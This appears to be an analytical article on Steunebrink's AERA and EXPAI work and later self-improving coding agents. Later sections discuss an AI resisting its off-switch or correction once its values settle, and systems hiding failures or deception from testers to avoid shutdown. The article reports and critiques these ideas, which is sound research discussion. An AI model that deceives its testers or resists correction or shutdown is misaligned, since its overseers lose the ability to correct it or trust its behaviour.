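A large group developed AERA, and Steunebrink was the third of thirteen authors on its main technical report. He told Muehlhauser that Eric Nivel did most of the work on Replicode, the programming platform that AERA runs on. He credited Kristinn Thórisson with working out what a system needs to grow stably from a small beginning, an approach Thórisson calls constructivist AI. Steunebrink's clearest individual contribution is as first author of the paper on resource-bounded machines, which connected AERA to Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity.

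AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" means the system's parts produce and maintain one another. "Endogenous" means its behavior comes from its own goals and operation, so people can instruct it but not control it directly. "Reflective" means it can observe and analyze what it is doing.

Designers start the system with a seed, a small amount of knowledge and goals. The seed contains drives, which are permanent top-level goals or constraints. A drive such as "keep operating successfully" is too vague to observe, so hand-written models in the seed link it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. The seed also contains some basic commands, a few models of what they do, and the categories in which the sensors report.

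A model in AERA links two patterns, usually a cause and an effect. Suppose a delivery robot has the model "if someone rings the bell at the depot, the door opens". AERA can run it in either direction:

- **Forward:** the robot observes that someone has rung the bell and predicts that the door will open.
- **Backward:** the robot has the goal of an open door and produces the subgoal of ringing the bell.

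The prediction or subgoal can match a pattern in another model, which then produces another prediction or subgoal, and so on. A chain of subgoals ends in a command the robot can carry out, such as pressing a button. Before committing to a subgoal, the system simulates its consequences and checks whether it would interfere with a more valuable goal.

AERA acquires new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal in a way it had not predicted. It then looks through recent observations for something that came before the unexpected outcome and guesses that this was the cause. Nivel and colleagues say that this is closer to guessing than to proving. Many of the guesses are bound to be wrong, and the system relies on later testing to remove them.

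AERA also learns when a model applies. In an example from the report, the system has to learn which buses go to Reykjavik University. Two yellow buses with different license plates, both on line 19, go there, but yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 do not. By comparing these cases, the system can form a condition that requires line 19 and ignores the license plate.

### The life of a model

AERA scores each model by its record:

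$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{all predictions} + 1}$$

Adding one to the denominator keeps the scores of new models low. A model that has been right one time out of one scores 0.5, while one that has been right 99 times out of 99 scores 0.99. The system multiplies the scores of models in a chain, so a plan that depends on three models at 0.8 scores about 0.51. The system uses these scores, along with the urgency and value of its goals, to decide what to compute first.

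AERA has two thresholds for a model's reliability. When a model falls below the higher one, it can no longer produce subgoals, and it makes predictions only "silently", meaning that other models cannot build on them. AERA keeps checking these predictions, so the model can recover. If its reliability falls below the lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

The table shows the doorbell model going through this process. The numbers, including the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2, are invented for illustration. The event that prompted the model counts as its first success.

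| What happens | Correct predictions | Reliability | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone rings, and the door opens unexpectedly | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | Created and in use |
| The next three rings open the door | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | In use |
| The bell breaks, and six rings fail | 4 of 10 | 4/11 ≈ 0.36 | Out of use |
| After a repair, two rings open the door | 6 of 12 | 6/13 ≈ 0.46 | In use again |
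| The depot switches to key cards, and 18 rings fail | 6 of 30 | 6/31 ≈ 0.19 | Deleted |

In the last row, AERA stops using the model at the third failure and deletes it after 15 more silent predictions. AERA can also learn from the failures. If a light on the bell was off whenever a ring failed, AERA may learn a condition that blocks the model while the light is off.

This simple score would react too slowly for a model with a long history. A model that had been right 400 times out of 500 would need more than 500 further failures in a row to fall below 0.4. AERA therefore bases the switch on a temporary score, computed as if the model had only a fixed number of observations.

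Nivel and colleagues argue that this process makes proofs unnecessary. In their view, adding a model is safe because it starts with a low score and has little influence until evidence accumulates, and removing one is safe because it has already performed badly. They accept that the surviving model is the best available rather than the best possible, and that the method could fail in an environment that gives too little information or is too deceptive.

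### The interview experiments

The group tested a version of AERA called S1 on conversations between two people, an interviewer and an interviewee. They met in a simulated videoconference where each saw the other as an animated figure at a table. Motion sensors and microphones recorded their gestures and speech. S1 received this data live, then took the place of one of them. Its seed included goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question.

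In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to pick up colored cubes and spheres and put them elsewhere on the table. The speech consisted of short phrases such as "take the cube" and "put it there". S1 learned that "there" went with a pointing gesture, that "it" referred to the object currently most important to its goals, and that a hand must grasp an object before it can move it. It also learned that it could get an object moved by asking someone else to move it.

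The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with six objects on the table, including a glass bottle and a newspaper. S1 had a vocabulary of 100 words but no grammar or list of permitted sentences.

| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Observation time | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors counted afterwards | 0 | 0 |

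In the most impressive test, the group added a time limit to the interview. S1 had seen the human interviewer interrupt near the end as time ran out. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted the human. A system that had only memorized the order of events would probably not have done this.

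The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers found no errors when they inspected videos of S1, but they do not mention independent judges or say how many turns they checked. Recordings from the recycling interview lasted tens of minutes in each role. The observation sessions had about 400 turns an hour, and at that rate half an hour would contain about 200. Even with no errors in 200 turns, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. The researchers also analyzed the timing of the conversations statistically and found similar patterns of asking and answering with and without S1. S1 behaved somewhat more simply than the humans and seemed to take turns slightly more slowly in the second experiment.

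The test conditions were also favorable. In the first experiment, the people S1 observed were two of the system's developers, who tried not to make mistakes. In the second, S1 afterwards talked to one of the people it had watched. The researchers limited the speech recognizer to 100 words because it made too many errors in live conversation. They believed S1's skills would carry over to other people but did not test this. They also did not train a different learning system on the same conversations, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from AERA's design and how much from the seed and the narrow task.

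The S1 demonstration also left out one of the abilities most relevant to self-improvement, though the group had built it and said it worked. AERA can record how busy it is and how often it misses deadlines, and it could use models of this data to manage its own resources. When overloaded, for example, it could raise the reliability thresholds so that fewer models remained active. The experiments therefore show that S1 could learn a complicated task by watching, but not that it could get better at learning, as recursive self-improvement requires.

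### AERA after 2013

Nivel and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it was too early to say whether AERA would scale up, and that they would have to show that it did before claiming bounded self-improvement in general. They also acknowledged that because AERA learned only from surprises, it had difficulty with causes it could not observe directly, and it could not design experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

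The group continued to publish on these questions. OpenAERA's own *Publications* list includes a 2014 conference paper on learning natural language that won a best-paper award. Later papers cover building up knowledge over time (2018), transferring it between tasks (2020), reasoning about causes under uncertainty (2023) and systems that explain themselves (2023). The newest entries date from 2023, and judging by their titles, none of the listed papers reports the scalability test that the group had called for. Steunebrink co-authored several of the listed papers up to 2016 but none after that.

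He and Nivel later worked on a system with a different foundation. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) outlined the principles of Holon, which is meant to infer the properties of a whole from those of its parts. It combines symbolic and numerical reasoning and draws on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the relations between them. They argue that such a system must be able to reason about itself, because it has to determine whether a desired property still holds when it combines parts.

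## Growing safe machines through experience and teaching

In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed an approach to safety, using AERA as an existing example of a class of systems they called experience-based AI (EXPAI). People would start a self-improving machine from a small seed, teach it, and keep testing whether it understands what they want, instead of proving in advance how it will behave.

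### Objections to relying on proof

A proof shows what a machine will do if certain assumptions hold. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that assumptions about the real world will always be idealized, inaccurate and incomplete, so a proof gives no assurance once the machine meets a situation its designers did not foresee. They also doubt that designers are wise enough to choose the right utility function, on which the value of a Gödel machine's proofs depends.

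Requiring proof also makes it hard for a machine to trust its successors. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove the general statement that everything it proves is true. A machine that must prove a successor's reasoning sound before approving it therefore cannot approve one that uses the same axioms. It could only approve successors with weaker axioms, so each generation would lose reasoning power.

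The last objection is that a machine has to find a beneficial change before it can prove that the change is beneficial. Either the designers need tremendous foresight to supply powerful enough axioms, or the search will probably take too long to be practical.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, had already approached the problem of trust through proof. They agree that it affects Gödel machines. One workaround is a ladder of theories, each strong enough to prove that the one below is reliable. A machine that starts on the seventh rung can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches the bottom. A more promising result is an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next reliable, though only for certain kinds of statement, such as that the AI never destroys the world. This would permit any number of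 rewrites, but they could not extend it to Gödel machines, and they called a fully satisfying solution an open problem. In later work, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares also warn that the difficulty may persist in systems that don't rely on proofs. An agent might want a button pressed but not care when. It can reason that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have good reason to think a later version will. Every version can therefore justify waiting, and the button is never pressed. This reasoning requires only that the agent trust its successors enough, and a design based on probabilities turned out to have almost the same flaw. EXPAI avoids the flaw as long as the system judges changes by their results instead of reasoning about them beforehand. But an EXPAI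 system also plans by simulating the consequences of its goals, and a planner that counts on its own later decisions could still postpone acting forever.

The disagreement about the physical world is smaller than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic a good tool for reasoning about program code, but not about the environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Steunebrink and colleagues accept that programmers might formally verify parts of an EXPAI system. The objection about the resources needed to find proofs remains unanswered, because Fallenstein and Soares assume that the machine has an intelligent component that suggests changes and supplies the proofs.

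### What an EXPAI system can change

An EXPAI system stores its knowledge in granules, the smallest units that it can add or delete. It changes itself only by adding or deleting granules. These changes are fine-grained, because each granule is small, and additive, so new knowledge joins the old without overwriting it. They are also tentative, rated over time and revertible, like AERA's changes to its models. A new granule can make predictions, but it cannot produce subgoals until experience has proved its value.

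People give the system goals, which describe states to reach, and constraints, which describe states to avoid. They can revise both while it runs, as they learn more about what they should have asked for. When the system simulates a subgoal before committing to it, as AERA does, it must also check the effects against the constraints.

The system cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, here the routines that generate subgoals, as the 2013 report on AERA had recommended. It also cannot delete the goals that people have given it. One of these must be to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, so that it cannot ignore a violated constraint by choosing not to observe it. Steunebrink and colleagues concede that careful programming cannot rule out every way around these limits. For instance, a machine might alter its own hardware. They therefore want to test whether the machine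 has come to value its goals and constraints as well as understand them.

### The argument for self-improvement

Steunebrink and colleagues argue in eight steps that such a system will improve itself recursively:

1. The world has regularities that the system can exploit, and it is not too deceptive or adversarial, especially while a teacher and guardian protect the system early on.
2. Granules contain all the system's knowledge and skills and fully determine its behavior.
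3. The system learns by adding granules to explain surprises, deleting the worst performers, and compressing reliable ones into more general or faster forms.
4. It is curious: it looks for weak spots in its granules' ratings and sets itself goals to investigate them.
5. From 2 and 3, learning changes the whole system throughout its life.
6. From 1 and 4, the system continually gathers good experience.
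7. From 5 and 6, it improves itself.
8. Because it never stops running and always applies the best knowledge it has, it improves itself recursively.

Steunebrink and colleagues criticize proofs for not showing that a machine will keep to its purpose in "underspecified and adversarial circumstances", yet their own argument assumes that the world is not too adversarial. A guardian can ensure this in a laboratory but not for the rest of the machine's life, and granules that gained high confidence while the machine was protected may be wrong once it is not.

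As in the AERA report, they consider small, low-confidence additions safe. But confidence measures whether predictions come true, not whether it is acceptable to act on them. Suppose a delivery robot learns a granule predicting that people will jump aside when it drives straight at them. The granule is small and accurate, so its confidence will rise until the robot can use it to plan faster routes. If someone is then too slow to jump, the robot will hit them before the granule can be deleted.

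In the paper, a change has "epistemological integrity" if it does not break useful knowledge and skills, and "action integrity" if it does not lead to acts that violate constraints. The eight steps deal only with preserving knowledge. To avoid forbidden acts, the robot must simulate its plan and recognize that the plan could injure someone, so it must understand both people and the constraint.

The final step also goes further than the earlier ones support. Better knowledge can lead the system to better experiments and so to better granules, which is a form of recursive self-improvement. But the controller that turns knowledge and goals into actions follows a fixed procedure, and the argument does not show that the system gets better at adding, deleting and compressing granules. Experiments would be needed to find out how far the gains compound.

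### Testing a growing machine

Steunebrink and colleagues wanted to develop a "Test Theory", a method for gradually gaining justified trust in a machine. They expected it to alternate lessons, play and tests, much as schools do. But a schoolteacher can assume that a pupil has a working brain, ready to acquire understanding and adopt values. People growing a machine are still developing its brain while they test it, and still working out which values to require.

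Each test has five parts. A set of requirements defines the task, an agent attempts it under pressure, and a stakeholder evaluates the performance and decides on the consequences. The stakeholder may deploy the system, send it back for more lessons, or scrap it and start a new design. The result may also show that the requirements were wrong and need revision.

Designing such tests requires a way to calculate how demanding a task is. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, which Steunebrink co-wrote for the same conference, gives a simple example. A vehicle on a frictionless surface must travel just over eight units of distance in under five seconds without using up its ten units of energy. At full power, it runs out of energy after one second and coasts to the target, arriving after 2.863 seconds. At very low power, it saves 8.52 units of energy but takes 9.865 seconds. To meet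 both requirements, the agent must choose a power level in between, and a tester can make this harder by shortening the deadline.

The EXPAI paper defines pressure as the result of working close to the limits of two kinds of constraint, those of the task and long-term ones such as not harming people. If the delivery robot is late and the only quick route is a crowded corridor, the test shows which constraint the robot puts first. Testers should begin with situations in which failure would do little harm.

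Steunebrink and colleagues also want tests to measure understanding. An agent that understands something well knows how to make it, destroy it, and use it in both common and new ways. Their example is a picture of an upside-down table. An agent that answers only yes or no when asked whether this is a table shows very little understanding. A better answer is that it could serve as a table if turned over, because people use tables to keep things off the ground. An agent shows still more understanding if it works out for itself that it can climb on a table to reach something high.

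How an agent fails is also informative. Testers can gradually increase interference, for example by adding noise or removing resources. One agent's performance may decline slowly, so testers can see the decline and respond. A brittle agent fails suddenly, perhaps by violating a constraint. A robust agent may perform well for longer and then also fail suddenly. Steunebrink and colleagues do not consider such an agent untrustworthy if it recognizes the growing interference and reports in time that it is losing confidence.

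The paper reports no experiments of its own, on values or anything else. It refers to AERA's results, but S1 learned to hold an interview, not to obey an ethical constraint under pressure. The Future of Life Institute project was supposed to turn the outline into a widely applicable method. Steunebrink told Kumar that he and his colleagues were creating a "pedagogy" to determine what to teach a machine, in what order, and when to go on, teach it again or start over. Kumar lists three conference papers from 2016 and the AERA report of 2013 as the project's publications. The researchers had also drawn up requirements for teaching ethical values, which were still unpublished in October 2016. According to Kumar, Steunebrink had tested key aspects of this method "on audiences" at two events, which suggests discussion with other researchers rather than trials on a machine. Steunebrink's bibliography,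 *Bas R. Steunebrink*, also lists a 2017 paper, *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, described in its subtitle as a conceptual framework for artificial pedagogy.

### Values before the off-switch fails

On January 4, 2017, Steunebrink presented these ideas at an AI safety workshop of the Beneficial AI conference. In his slides, he responded to a list of proposed principles for designing AI. One principle made designers and builders responsible for the moral implications of advanced AI. He objected that this overlooked the machine's lifelong learning, and argued that greater responsibility lies with its teachers and with the people and institutions that accredit, manage and monitor those teachers. Another principle required any system that modifies its own algorithms to keep the whole new system verifiably safe. He called this approach "wrong and unsafe" because it missed what he saw as the crux, that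 the AI must understand how a series of steps, each leading to the next, can end up breaking an ethical constraint.

He then argued that whoever controls a powerful entity must be at least as powerful. If an AI becomes much more powerful than people and their tools, therefore, only it can control itself. Its ethical values must settle into stable constraints before it can stop someone from pressing the off-switch, whether by force or by persuasion. He called this point the "deadline of control".

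The premise about power is open to question. A guard with a key can hold a much stronger prisoner, so control depends on whether the AI can get around the particular means used to contain it, which might happen before or after it becomes more powerful overall. The conclusion also conflicts with another part of EXPAI. People are supposed to be able to revise a system's requirements because they will make mistakes, but Kumar reports that values must settle so that the agent feels compelled to protect them against "violation and interference". An agent that succeeds in this might also resist teachers who discover that they taught it the wrong thing, so Steunebrink's deadline is also the last reliable opportunity to correct the teaching.

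A capable system might behave well only while people are testing it. The description of a 2016 workshop that Kumar lists among Steunebrink's activities raises a similar worry that systems that can plan may have incentives to hide failures that would get them shut down. Test Theory creates such an incentive, since a system that fails may be discarded.

According to the paper, people must test the system regularly while it is growing, before it becomes too powerful or capable of deception. This would help if deception appeared late and could be recognized. But a system that can already deceive its testers might hide that ability, and they would then keep relying on meaningless results. Good behavior at an early stage also shows little about what the system will do once it has more options. In the 2017 talk, Steunebrink criticized judging an AI as a black box and wanted to identify the internal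 components that produce understanding. Inspecting granules might therefore supplement tests of behavior, but neither the paper nor the slides explain how to recognize deception in the granules.

### Work on command and self-improving coding agents

The bibliography contains no later title about teaching, testing or values. Its two entries for 2022 are *The Road to General Intelligence*, a book Steunebrink wrote with Nivel and others, and the paper on the Holon system. The paper's subtitle describes artificial general intelligence as "work on command", which suggests a machine that does whatever job people give it, an aim closer to the pragmatic automation he pursued at NNAISENSE than to raising a child.

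Other researchers have since replaced proof with testing in systems built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent studies its own test results, proposes an improvement and creates a new agent by editing its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify. The system favors agents with high scores and few descendants, but it may also pick a weak one, because that agent might lead to a better one.

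After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, up from 20 percent for the original. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, the gains soon tapered off. This is evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents, a possibility the AERA experiments did not test.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They therefore rate an agent $a$ by its whole family:

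$$\text{family score}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{all tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

The correlation for this score was 0.78. Starting with an agent that solved 40 percent of the tasks, their method reached 56.7 percent and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent. The difference was only two tasks, but their method needed less than half the computing time. If the finding extends beyond coding, it is a reason for caution in Test Theory, because a machine's test results today may be a poor guide to how it will develop.

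Like EXPAI, these systems judge changes by experience, but the consequences of a failed change differ. The coding agents work in a test environment that researchers reset after each trial, and a bad version goes unused. An EXPAI system runs only once, without resets, and changes itself while acting in the world. Schmidhuber co-authored *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which also cites 2013 work by Nivel and colleagues as an earlier example of self-improving agents, but neither fact shows that EXPAI influenced the design.

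The benchmarks measure programming skill but not whether agents respect constraints. Zhang and colleagues warn that if tests leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. For future systems, they suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. *Hyperagents* (2026) instead leaves less of the system fixed, extending the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.
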